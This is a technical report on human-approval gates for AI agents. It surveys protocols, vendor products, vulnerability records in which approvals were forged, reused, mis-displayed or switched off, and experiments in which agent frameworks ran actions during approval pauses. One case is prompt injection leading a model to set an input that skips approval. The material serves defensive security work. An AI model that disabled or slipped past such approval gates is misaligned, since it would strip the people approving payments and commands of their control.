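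Tools that run on the user's computer usually get their credentials from their environment, such as the computer's settings. If the agent can run commands in that environment, it may be able to read a credential and use it to bypass the approval gate.

MCP's "Step-Up Authorization Flow" is a way for a client to get more permission, whereas the similarly named step-up authentication checks the person again. When a token lacks the scope for a tool call, the server rejects the call and the client requests a token with wider scopes. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that MCP has not adopted RFC 9470, so a server has no standard way to demand a recent login. WorkOS sells login software, but MCP's own specification also leaves RFC 9470 out of its list of standards.

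Products have gaps here too. WorkOS acknowledges that its setting for the maximum age of a login is not documented for the address MCP clients use, and it recommends a separate approval in a browser instead. The request for wider scopes also may not reach the user. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported having to log out and start again to grant a missing permission. This is one complaint about one version, so it does not show how common the problem is.

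MCP lets a server pause a tool call to request information from a person, either through a form or at a web address (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A form's answer comes back through the client, so a "yes" alone does not prove that the manager gave it. If the server uses a web address, it must verify the identity of whoever opens the link. This prevents an attack, described by WorkOS, in which one user tricks another into completing a request. A payment server could use the web address to send the manager to the company's login page and obtain an authenticated decision there.

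After the pause, the client resends the original call with the answer attached. The server has to check that the parameters have not changed since the manager approved them and that the approval has not already been used. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP does not directly ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once. The server therefore needs its own record of used approvals.

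Servers that need to track state between calls can give the model an identifier to pass back as an argument, as Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends. If the identifier refers to an approval, the model could attach it to a different payment from the one approved. The server should therefore store the approved parameters itself and use the identifier only to look them up.

Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between programs, notes that under the MCP specification there "should" be a person who can refuse any tool call. In a specification, "should" is a recommendation, so a company cannot infer from a product's MCP support that the product holds payments for approval.

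### Products and drafts that tie an approval to an action

Several companies sell approval systems for agents. Their descriptions show what features the systems offer, but not whether those features withstand attack. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, Hypr's AgentPass keeps tool credentials in a gateway, following the principle of credential confinement, and has a supervisor approve sensitive operations with a passkey. But Hypr can route and block coding agents' traffic on macOS, while its support for Windows 11 focuses on reporting what agents do. A company that uses both might have a gate on its Macs but little more than a log on its Windows computers.

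Trust Stamp's system for banks shows customers a transaction and requires a live selfie to approve it. Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions* reports that either the bank or the agent can trigger the request. Having the bank trigger it would be safer, because a manipulated agent could omit the request. Cloudflare's *human in the loop* feature can hold a workflow for months while it waits for an answer, far longer than the two minutes in CIBA's example, but the company using it still has to establish who answered and whether the payment still makes sense by then.

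In September 2026, iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), an experimental design with a partial implementation and test data. Under HAPS, a system pauses an action, shows it to a person, obtains proof of that person's presence and approval, and verifies the proof before the action proceeds. HAPS does not prescribe the form of proof. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes HAPS as binding a provider's assertion of presence and approval to a machine-readable action. The executor must therefore trust the provider that made the assertion.

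A month later, iProov launched a service based on HAPS. After a face check, the service issues a signed, single-use credential for the exact action. If the amount or destination changes, the credential no longer matches and the system blocks the payment. A policy engine from another company, Cerbos, determines which actions need approval. If the policy omits a payment tool, or the agent has another route to the bank, iProov's service never receives a request.

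IETF participants have also proposed approval formats in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents, not standards. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a protocol for people to confirm agents' decisions, but the draft has expired. The *PSEA Token Profile* (2026) ties a person's signature to the action the executor carries out, but it does not cover a compromised screen that shows the person something else.

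*OASNT* (2026) does include the displayed text. The approver's device shows the text, obtains the approval and signs the result with a key in secure hardware. The executor then recomputes every link between the approval and the action from its own record, so it doesn't have to rely on the device's description of the payment. The software that displays the text must still be trustworthy, because no other component observes the approver.

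None of the protocols guarantees coverage, because a protocol has no effect on a payment that never reaches it. The EU rule does better within its scope because it applies to the payment provider, which carries out the transfer. In the table, "guaranteed" means a conforming product must provide the property, "optional" means it may, and "integrator" means the company has to add it. The HAPS column is based on iProov's description of its service.

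| Property | CIBA | RFC 9396 | RFC 9470 | MCP, July 2026 | EU dynamic linking | HAPS service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Guaranteed for payments in scope | Integrator |
| **Binding** | Integrator | Guaranteed that the executor can get the details; integrator for the comparison | Integrator | Integrator | Guaranteed for amount and payee | Guaranteed |
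| **Authenticity** | Guaranteed for identity; integrator for authority to approve | Integrator | Optional, through strength and age of login | Guaranteed for identity at a web address; integrator for forms | Guaranteed | Guaranteed, through iProov's face check |
| **Single use** | Guaranteed for the request; integrator for the token | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
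| **Fail closed** | Guaranteed until the provider issues a token; integrator afterwards | Guaranteed for malformed requests; integrator otherwise | Guaranteed once the service demands a new login | Integrator | Guaranteed if amount or payee changes | Guaranteed if approval is missing or the action changes |
| **Faithful display** | Optional text | Integrator for how the details appear | Integrator | Integrator | Guaranteed for amount and payee | Guaranteed |

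## What vulnerability records and incident reports show

Developers who connect these protocols to an agent have to supply the missing properties themselves, and sometimes they leave one out. When somebody finds such a gap in a released product, the vendor or the finder often reports it to a public database. Most entries have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so everybody can refer to a flaw by the same name. NIST maintains the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and OSV and GitLab also run databases. Flaws in open-source software often also have an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub, with an identifier that starts with GHSA.

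Many entries include a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is high and 9 or more is critical. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. It often comes from the vendor or from a security company that registered the flaw, and the same flaw can have different scores in two databases.

### When the check is unreachable

An attack that predates the spread of AI agents shows why a gate should fail closed. As early as May 2021, Russian state-sponsored hackers entered the network of a non-governmental organisation that protected its logins with Duo, an MFA service owned by Cisco. In March 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI described the case in *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access*, which identifies two default settings that helped the attackers.

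One Duo default let anyone who signed in to a dormant account register a new device for it. Duo had dropped one such account after long inactivity, but the organisation's own directory still accepted its easily guessed password. The other default let people log in without the second check when Duo's Windows software could not reach Duo's server. The attackers, who had gained administrator rights through an unrelated Windows flaw, deliberately cut that connection. This effectively disabled MFA for the organisation's active accounts, and the attackers reached its email and cloud storage.

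CISA and the FBI advised organisations to require MFA for every user and to review their settings for both problems. They also recommended disabling inactive accounts in every system, installing security updates, and setting alerts for changes to security-related accounts or groups. They noted that any MFA product can fail open. CISA has since archived the advisory, so it is a record of what happened and not a guide to Duo's current settings.

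Letting people in during an outage avoids locking out the whole staff, which can look reasonable if outages are accidents, but it makes much less sense if an attacker can cause the outage. For the 48,000-euro invoice, refusing to pay while the approval service is down might cost the company a late fee. The case also suggests that registering a new phone for the finance manager should require strong approval, because anyone who can register one can then produce approvals that the executor will accept as genuine.

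The coding tool Cursor had a more recent flaw of this kind. Its agent needs approval to write outside the user's project folder, so the software works out where a file path really leads before writing. When that check failed, Cursor wrote the file anyway, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549*. A malicious agent could make the check fail. Version 3.0 fixes the flaw. In June 2026, CISA rated the flaw's potential technical impact "total" and listed no exploitation.

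### Approvals from the wrong party

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of components for building agents, can hold a tool call until somebody confirms it. In July 2026, Google disclosed that an attacker who could alter or insert events in a session's history could forge the confirmation and run tools without permission. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) lists three checks that the software lacked:

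- whether the agent running the tool actually had that tool
- whether the tool required confirmation at all
- whether the arguments in the confirmation matched those in the original call

Google rated the flaw 9.3 (critical), and NIST had not published its own score. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version.

The missing comparison of arguments is a failure of binding. The other two checks limit which tools a confirmation can start. But none of the three checks proves that a person gave the confirmation. If an attacker can write to the history, a forged answer with the correct arguments might still look valid. A gate also needs proof of origin, such as a signature from the authenticator or a separate record of approvals that the agent cannot change.

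PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, had a simpler problem with approvals over the chat service Discord. After posting a request, it treated any message from a human in that channel as an approval if the text looked like a yes. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8579-rgg5-ph2m* (2026), the software did not require a reply to the specific request or check the sender against a list of approvers. The June 2026 advisory lists the flaw's severity as 8.8, and version 4.6.59 fixes it. The gate could fail without an attacker, because a colleague who answered "yes" to an unrelated question in the channel could have approved a pending action.

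Network-AI, which coordinates several agents, did not check who was using its server for approving high-risk actions. Another program on the same machine, or a website the operator visited, could approve a request. NVD's *CVE-2026-58482 Detail*, published in July 2026, has no severity score from NIST. Network-AI 5.12.2 lets operators set a secret that callers must present to approve or refuse requests.

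That secret is optional. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, which offers little protection if the agent runs there too. A company that installs the update without setting a secret therefore seems to leave the agent able to approve its own actions. If the company does set a secret, it has to store it where the agent cannot read it.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and can control through chat apps. It had a permission check for approvals, but in versions before 2026.2.2, a client allowed to send messages but not to approve commands could avoid the check by approving them through the chat. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) attributes this to an internal component that handled the chat message with its own, wider permissions. The component was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler.

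The record also shows that severity scores can change. VulnCheck, a security company, revised its assessment the day after NVD received the record in March 2026. It added that an attacker would need some existing access, and it no longer expected an attack to expose confidential data. Under the standard formula, those changes lower the score from 9.8 to 8.1.

### Approvals that covered too much

PraisonAI also stored approvals by tool name, without the arguments. After a user approved one harmless terminal command, the agent could run any other terminal command in the same context without asking. *Approve What, Exactly?* warns about this weakness. If a payment gate worked this way, approving a 20-euro bill would also approve the 48,000-euro invoice that came after it.

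GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026) described the flaw in PraisonAI's approval memory in April, with a score of 5.5. NVD's *CVE-2026-56074 Detail* (2026), published in June, lists a score of 6.8, or medium. The GitLab advisory adds that PraisonAI gave each command a copy of the program's environment settings, which could include passwords and keys. Restricting access to those credentials would have limited the damage even with the faulty approval memory.

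NVD lists the fixed version of PraisonAI as 1.5.128, but GitLab lists it as 4.5.128. Companies that use PraisonAI should check the project's release notes before concluding that they have the fix.

Comparing arguments is still not enough if an argument refers to something that can change. In OpenClaw, a user could approve running a script, and somebody could then rewrite the script before it ran. The approval still matched because the command stayed the same. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) rates the severity of this gap between check and use at 6.3.

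OpenClaw's first fix for the flaw, on 7 March 2026, covered several kinds of script, but a review the next day found two kinds it had missed. The complete fix followed on 9 March and shipped in version 2026.3.8. It takes a snapshot of the script at approval and blocks the script from running if it differs from that snapshot. A payment gate would need the same protection if the manager approved a file containing a batch of payments, because the account numbers inside could later change while the file's name stayed the same.

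Another OpenClaw flaw let someone reuse an approval after changing the environment settings for a command. The fix planned for version 2026.2.26 accepts an approval only if the command, working folder, agent, session and a hash of the environment are all unchanged. This prevents reuse in a changed context, but does not stop the same approval from being used again for an identical request. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25122* notes that most default single-user installations do not rely on the affected function, so the practical risk is typically lower.

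### Ways around the gate

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a hosted harness that runs agents for customers. *CVE-2026-18830*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 4 August 2026, describes how an authenticated user could make the harness run a tool without involving the model. The service accepted a tool call from the user as though the model had proposed it, and so skipped the security controls associated with the model step. AWS classed the issue as "Important" but gave no numerical score. It added a check that rejects such calls, and customers did not have to install anything.

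The flaw gave access only to tools the customer had already configured for that harness. AWS does not mention human approval, and the flaw's effect on an approval gate would depend on where the customer had placed it. A gate that checked only the model's proposals could miss the call, but an executor that required a valid approval record before paying would still have rejected it.

Administrators of PraisonAI could require manual approval, but two parts of its web chat interface replaced that setting with automatic approval just after loading it, without notifying anyone. GitLab's *GHSA-qwgj-rrpj-75xm* (2026) gives the flaw, disclosed in April 2026, a severity score of 8.8, and OSV's *CVE-2026-56075* (2026) gives it 8.7. Version 4.5.128 fixes it. An administrator who checked the configuration would have seen the correct value, so only trying a gated action in the interface would have revealed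 the problem.

In Strands Agents, an open-source kit from Amazon, the model could turn off the approval gate. The kit's terminal tool asked a person for approval before running a command, but one of its inputs let it skip this step. Because the model fills in the tool's inputs, an attacker could use prompt injection to make it set that input. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) disclosed the flaw on 3 August and lists version 0.8.0 as the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.5.

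Three weeks later, AWS disclosed a similar flaw in the same package. The tool for running Python code had its own switch for skipping approval, and the model could set that switch through another tool that makes several calls at once. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.2 for the flaw. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), version 0.8.5 reads the switch only from the operator's environment, so a caller can no longer supply it. For customers who could not update immediately, AWS advised removing one of the two tools and keeping the code tool away from agents that read untrusted content.

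Bhattarai and Vu's command-gate theorem assumes that the model has no part in deciding whether an action may run, and these two flaws violate that assumption. A developer can check whether the assumption holds by listing everything that can disable a gate and who controls each item. Removing a switch that disables the gate from one tool's inputs does not help if a second tool can still pass it along.

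PraisonAI had several other flaws in which an outsider could change the approval policy:

- A workflow file sent to its job service could declare a dangerous tool already approved, and the service did not require a login. GitLab's *GHSA-4869-x4pr-q22x* (2026) listed no patched version in June.
- An untrusted "recipe", a packaged set of steps for an agent, could approve its own use of a dangerous tool although the user had not permitted such tools. GitLab's *GHSA-7qw2-w5rc-37x2* traces this to a policy check that looked at one file while the workflow took its tools and approvals from another.
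- Under the default settings, anybody who could reach the gateway could edit the list of tools that needed no approval. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2901* (2026) rates this at 7.9.

In each case, PraisonAI's approval function could follow its policy and still let the action run, because the wrong party had written the policy. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof has to cover these files and lists.

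### What the approver saw

In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that approval prompts in several coding assistants could show the name of a harmless file when the edit would actually change a sensitive one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had not released a fix by then. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, arguing that users who trust a folder and approve an edit are responsible for that decision.

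SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google, one of the affected vendors, owns Wiz, but this doesn't settle who is right. Trusting a folder may well be the user's mistake, but a user who sees the wrong file name has not approved the actual edit. Wiz recommended that the software determine the real destination before asking for approval and flag any edit outside the project.

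OpenClaw's display problems were less disputed. Its approval screen could show only the beginning of a very long command, while the executor ran the full text after approval. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), published in July, rates the severity at 8.0 and lists 2026.5.18 as the fixed version.

In an earlier flaw, OpenClaw tidied the spacing in the text it used to identify an approved command, but ran the original. The program that ran could therefore differ from the one the approver had seen, as GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) explains. Gervais's advice to build the approval screen from the same description that the executor enforces would prevent this kind of mismatch.

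### The OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw appears often in these databases. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 OpenClaw advisories from the eleven weeks between 31 January and 15 April 2026. It groups them by the component in which the flaw occurred and compares the full set with a snapshot from February.

| Component | What it does | February snapshot | Full set, April |
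|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gateway | Connects the other components and checks their permissions | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | Receives messages from chat platforms | 35 | 119 |
| Command-policy engine | Decides which commands may run and looks up approvals | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the agent's requests to its tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | Isolates commands from the rest of the computer | 17 | 39 |
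| Plugin and skill distribution | Installs extensions | 7 | 28 |
| Agent context | Holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | Gives access to the user's computer | 0 | 3 |
| Model provider connection | Exchanges text with the AI model | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | Carries messages from one agent to another | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **190** | **470** |

Many of the advisories concern problems other than approval bypasses, such as leaked credentials or access to files outside a permitted folder, so these counts do not measure how often approval can be bypassed. The 77 advisories in the command-policy engine do not provide a usable estimate either, because some may be unrelated to human approval and approvals can also fail in other components. In one gateway flaw, for example, a client that was allowed to run commands could also rewrite the rules about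 which commands needed approval. OpenClaw's developers blocked that route, and Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a separate and more trusted procedure for changing such rules.

The command-policy engine checked the text of a command, but the computer could interpret that text differently. This mismatch caused the engine's flaws, and it matters to anyone who gates terminal commands. Developers patched three such flaws between 22 and 24 February, each in a separate change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden commands would not solve the problem. The engine has to work out what the computer will do and refuse any command it cannot interpret reliably. A payment tool with separate fields for the amount and the account is much easier to check than a free-form command.

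Mistakes about identity were also common. Thirteen of the earlier advisories involved lists of permitted senders that relied on names people could change, even though the chat platforms provided permanent account numbers. Anyone who took a listed name could pass the check. A payment gate that identified the finance manager by display name would have the same weakness.

OpenClaw's developers had an automated test confirming that their software for Telegram accepted senders by username. The test passed because the code did what they intended. When they repaired the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result. A long list of passed tests doesn't show that a company's gate is safe if those tests cover only what the gate should allow.

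Suwansathit and colleagues think the errors recurred because each component had its own rules for whom to trust. OpenClaw had 15 separate connections to chat platforms and no shared code for verifying identity. They propose a common check that every new connection must use. This fits the argument for putting the final check in the executor, where several routes to a payment can meet, although a mistake in that check would then affect all of them.

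They also describe a malicious OpenClaw extension that avoided the command-policy engine. It posed as a tool for financial data and supplied false installation instructions, which the agent would pass on to the user. A user who followed them would run the harmful program themselves. An approval gate on the agent's actions cannot stop that, because the agent only gives advice.

### How far such records can be trusted

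A vulnerability record can establish that a particular version of a product lacked a check. This evidence is especially useful when the vendor confirms the flaw and publishes a fix. The records from Google and Amazon show that missing checks occur in products from large companies with experienced security teams, as well as in small open-source projects.

Vulnerability records and incident reports cannot show how common these flaws are, because that would require knowing how many products have approval gates and how thoroughly researchers have examined each one. PraisonAI's many entries might mean that its gates are unusually weak, or that its public code attracted more attention. A product with no entries may be secure or may not have been examined.

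The OpenClaw collection grew because the software had become extremely popular within weeks and more people were searching it for flaws. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February, researchers added 150 in the rest of that month, and another 247 followed by mid-April. This growth should not be read as a sudden decline in the software's quality. Between the two snapshots, the command-policy engine's share of the advisories fell from 24% to 16%, even though its count rose from 46 to 77.

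Counts can also include the same flaw twice. GitLab's *GHSA-wwrj-437c-ppq4* (2026) is a withdrawn duplicate of the advisory about scripts that could change after approval. Security labels in a project's own issue tracker are even less reliable. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected 358 OpenClaw issues with a security label. After checking by hand, they kept only the 180 that described a concrete security concern. They stress that not all of these are verified, exploitable vulnerabilities.

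What a vendor promises to protect can determine whether a weakness gets a record. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that could run commands from a malicious project's configuration files, but only if the user had agreed to trust the project. AWS still treated it as a vulnerability, whereas Anthropic, in the dispute over file names, cited the user's trust in a folder as a reason not to. OpenClaw's developers regard signed-in operators and installed plugins as trusted unless they cross a separate boundary such as an approval, according to GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698*. A search for CVE numbers will therefore miss behaviour that one vendor considers acceptable and another would fix.

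The records contain even less information about how often attackers have used these flaws. Google's severity rating for the ADK flaw includes the label "proof of concept", which means that demonstration code exists but the assessor knows of no attempted attacks. The AWS bulletins on AgentCore and Strands Agents do not report attacks either. The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a forged approval can look genuine in an ordinary log and a victim might never discover the bypass.

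Incident reports could fill part of this gap if they established that an action required approval and happened without valid approval. Of the cases above, the attack on Duo's customer comes closest, because investigators found both the disabled check and the access that followed. But it involved people logging in to a network, not an AI agent waiting for approval. Unless the operator explains which approval was required and how it failed, a report that an agent deleted a database could just as well describe a missing gate or an approver's bad decision as a bypass.

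## Experiments on the approval functions of agent frameworks

Running the same test on several products compares their designs more fairly than vulnerability records can. Agent frameworks are good candidates because many include a ready-made approval function. A weakness in that function can affect every company that uses it to require approval for payments.

In July 2026, Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, reported tests of six open-source frameworks. Khan started from what an operator would expect the words "pause", "reject" and "cancel" to mean, and set four requirements:

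- While a run waits for approval, no gated action takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- An approved action takes effect at most once, even if the software restarts a step.
- After somebody cancels a run or its time runs out, nothing more from it takes effect.

The first three overlap with properties a gate already needs, mainly coverage and single use. The fourth adds the ability to stop a run. If the finance manager learns that the 48,000-euro invoice is fake and cancels the run before the money has left, the software should not send the payment a few seconds later.

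Not every framework's maintainers promise all this in the documentation, so Khan treats a failure as a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or a design choice.

### Testing without a model

Khan's main tests use a script in place of a language model, and the script proposes the same actions every time. A framework tested with a real model might pass only because the model happened not to propose anything difficult. The script makes the result depend on the framework alone, and each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

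Khan recorded both when an action took effect and what the framework reported to its caller. A framework may report a run as paused or cancelled after one of its tools has already acted. In most tests, the action was only a log entry. In one demonstration, a tool sent a real web request to a local server, and the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

### Actions that ran during the pause

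Five of the six frameworks could pause for approval before running a tool. The sixth, CrewAI, collected feedback only afterwards, so Khan left it out of this comparison. In the other five, the pause stopped only the branch of work that contained it. A consequential action in a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding, and a rejection came too late to prevent it. Two of the five are the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, so the result covers four independent designs.

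Suppose the agent requests approval to pay the invoice and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The payment is held until the finance manager approves it, but the email goes out immediately. If the manager refuses, the company has already promised the supplier a payment it won't make.

Whether this counts as a bypass depends on what the company meant the approval to cover. If its policy gates only payments, the gate worked, but if the approval was supposed to cover the whole step, the email bypassed it. In Khan's tests, the approval request and the consequential action were in separate branches. The tests therefore show that a pause for approval in one branch does not necessarily stop actions in another, but not that a tool with its own approval requirement runs without approval.

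To find out whether the hand-written examples were unusual, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in the Python version of LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval pause and one to three actions with outside effects. LangGraph runs steps in rounds. All 577 actions that shared a round with the pause ran before the approval decision. None of the 363 actions downstream of the pause did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in a later round.

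Because these results are consistent, they suggest a scheduling rule rather than an occasional race, so a faster approver would not help. Developers can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by placing every action that needs the approval after it on the same path.

### Repeated and late actions

The frameworks differed much more on the other requirements.

| Framework | Held parallel work during the pause | Avoided repeating completed work after approval | Stopped tools after cancellation | Stopped tools after a deadline |
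|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | No | No | Only interruptible tools | No |
| LangGraph.js | No | No | No | No |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | Yes | Not tools on a separate thread | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Yes | Only interruptible tools | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes | Only interruptible tools | Yes, for interruptible tools |
| CrewAI | No gate before execution | Not tested | Not tools on a separate thread | No, and the caller had to wait |

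After an approval, both versions of LangGraph restart the paused step from its beginning. This repeats anything the step did before the approval request, such as entering the invoice in the accounts. LangGraph's documentation includes a warning to developers about this. The three frameworks that passed record completed work and skip it when they resume.

Whether cancellation worked depended on how the developer had written the tool. If the tool ran on a separate thread (a line of execution that the framework can't interrupt), the caller received confirmation of the cancellation, but the action still took effect afterwards. The Python frameworks could stop the same tool if the developer wrote it in an interruptible form. LangGraph.js could not stop it even then, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt that kind of work. An operator pressing "cancel" can't see these details.

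OpenAI's SDK sensibly handles part of this problem by rejecting any time limit on a tool it can't interrupt. The developer gets an error while building the agent, instead of a payment that goes out after its deadline. For two of the failures in the last column, those of Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph, Khan tested a deadline imposed from outside because neither framework had a built-in time limit for a run.

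Agent frameworks still had weak controls for stopping a run in November 2026. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls that several frameworks give operators. CrewAI 1.15.28 has a function that can check a tool call before it runs, but some errors in that function let the call proceed. It also has no command to cancel a run. Microsoft's AutoGen 0.7.5 cancels interruptible tools but lets the others finish. Under the July version of the Model Context Protocol, a server may ignore a cancellation.

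Stopping a run also has to withdraw any open approval requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which a request stays on the screen after the stop, somebody clicks "Allow", and the step runs. In the invoice example, the finance manager might cancel the run on a computer and then tap an old notice on a phone.

### Whether durable execution solves the problem

Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a widely known durable-execution engine. These engines save the result of every completed step so that a program can continue after a crash without redoing its work, and companies sometimes use them to avoid repeated payments.

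Temporal passed the test for repeated work. If an action finished before the approval request, it took effect only once, even after Khan shut down the program and made a new one rebuild its state from the full history. But a parallel action still ran while Temporal waited for a decision, and actions could take effect after a deadline. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to the engine. Khan does not count these results as broken promises, because Temporal does not promise anything stronger in its documentation.

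*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a follow-up study from August, tested another engine, DBOS. When the program crashed while waiting for approval, a new process took over and did not repeat the earlier action. A duplicate decision sent to a finished run had no effect. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long to process an answer as the LangGraph storage it would replace, but the difference is hardly noticeable when a manager needs several minutes to decide. The DBOS tests did not cover parallel work during a pause. The evidence from Temporal suggests that an engine of this kind works well against double payments but does not widen what an approval covers.

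### How often this would happen

The scripted tests show that these failures exist. Their frequency also depends on how often a model requests a combination of actions that the framework mishandles.

Khan connected four models to LangGraph and ran each model 100 times on each of three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, and a DeepSeek model for none. The action went ahead whenever a model requested the relevant combination, so the differences came from how often each model requested it, not from LangGraph.

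These results do not show that about 18% of approvals fail in practice. Khan wrote the tasks and chose these three because earlier trials showed that they tended to produce the combination. The test software also placed the approval pause and the consequential action in separate branches, which a careful developer might not do.

Khan also observed GPT-4o and Claude in a more natural sample, τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations written by other researchers. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. The authored tasks had produced turns that combined a change with a lookup, but neither model did this in the 71 τ-bench turns that included a change. GPT-4o requested several changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did.

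But a company can't rely on these habits. On five tasks that called for two consequential actions, such as releasing software and notifying people about it, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. Hostile instructions in the agent's input could also produce the risky combination. This happened in none of 100 runs for one model and in 95 of 100 for GPT-4o, with other models in between. These models are older than those in the November experiments described below, and newer ones may request the risky combination more or less often.

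Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports from other people that matched the failures. Six concerned repeated work, two cancellation, and five parallel approvals. None of those five described an action that took effect while somebody was deciding. Such harm may go unnoticed because the approver has little reason to check, but so far the evidence that it happens comes from experiments.

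### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework has three options when an approval and a consequential action share a step. It can make all such actions wait, let some of them go ahead, or send each one to a separate component that decides when it may run. Khan wrote one such component, SoundGate. It runs as its own process, so the framework's scheduling can't affect its decisions.

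A developer wraps each consequential tool in about 20 lines of code. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate an identifier for the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether it needs approval. The tool acts only if the reply is "release". SoundGate enforces four rules, one for each requirement:

- It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that somebody has rejected.
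- It releases each action only once, so a restarted step gets a refusal.
- It refuses everything from a run after somebody has cancelled it.

The framework still starts parallel work during a pause, but a wrapped tool now has to wait for its own release. Lookups and other harmless work can continue. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, no consequential action took effect during the pause. SoundGate also stopped the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks.

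To measure SoundGate's overhead, Khan ran 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench with automatic approval of every change. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent requested and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted about 37 seconds. Task scores differed from those without SoundGate in eight episodes, and in three of these the score was higher with it. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible because SoundGate refused nothing. Twenty episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on success rates.

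The choice of key is important, even though the code is only 20 lines long. If a restarted step produces a new key, SoundGate can't recognise the repeat and may release the payment again. In Khan's tests, developers' code gave each action a fixed name. With a name like "pay invoice 4711", the approval would remain valid even if the amount changed from 48,000 to 84,000 euros, because the signed decision covers the run, the key and the answer but not the payment details. Khan also suggests computing the key from the tool's inputs. This seems clearly better for payments, since any change to the amount or account would then require a new approval.

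SoundGate releases nothing when a signed decision is missing or forged. The wrapper also has to block the action if the service is unreachable. An operator can add a timer that rejects unanswered requests. The company is still responsible for making sure that what it displays is accurate.

### What Khan proved about SoundGate

Khan wrote a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic and used Verus, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to show that the model obeys the four rules when requests arrive one at a time. A second tool examined every possible order of events for up to four runs and three keys, about 75 million distinct states, and found no violation. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

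These proofs apply to the model, not the program that a company would install, so Khan tested whether the two match. Given the same 12 million random operations, the program and the model produced the same answer each time. For a smaller case with two runs and two keys, Khan compared them in every reachable state. Another tool checked the program itself with two threads competing to use it. These tests are strong evidence that the code matches the model, but they could miss a fault that appears only in a larger or more unusual situation.

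The effort exposed two defects that earlier tests had missed. One could cause SoundGate to release the same action twice, and the other could cause an action to be recorded as rejected after SoundGate had already released it. Khan fixed both and added tests for them.

All the guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning that every consequential action passes through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to wrap one payment tool, that tool can make payments without human approval.

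Khan shows how an operating system can enforce part of the condition. On Linux, network rules can prevent a tool from contacting anything except SoundGate, so a forgotten tool returns an error instead of making a payment. Further restrictions can cover files and communication between programs on the same machine. Under the strictest network rules, though, the payment tool presumably couldn't reach the bank even after an approval, so the company would need an executor outside the restricted area to send the payment.

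### Fixes and follow-up tests

Khan designed the tests, wrote the repair and then evaluated it, so independent confirmation matters. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and frameworks change quickly. Khan did not test hosted products such as ChatGPT because outsiders can't observe their internal scheduling.

By July, LangGraph's maintainers had acknowledged part of the problem. They had an open issue about steps that wait for several approvals at once, had merged a partial fix, and had closed three related bugs in January, but the general problem was still unsolved.

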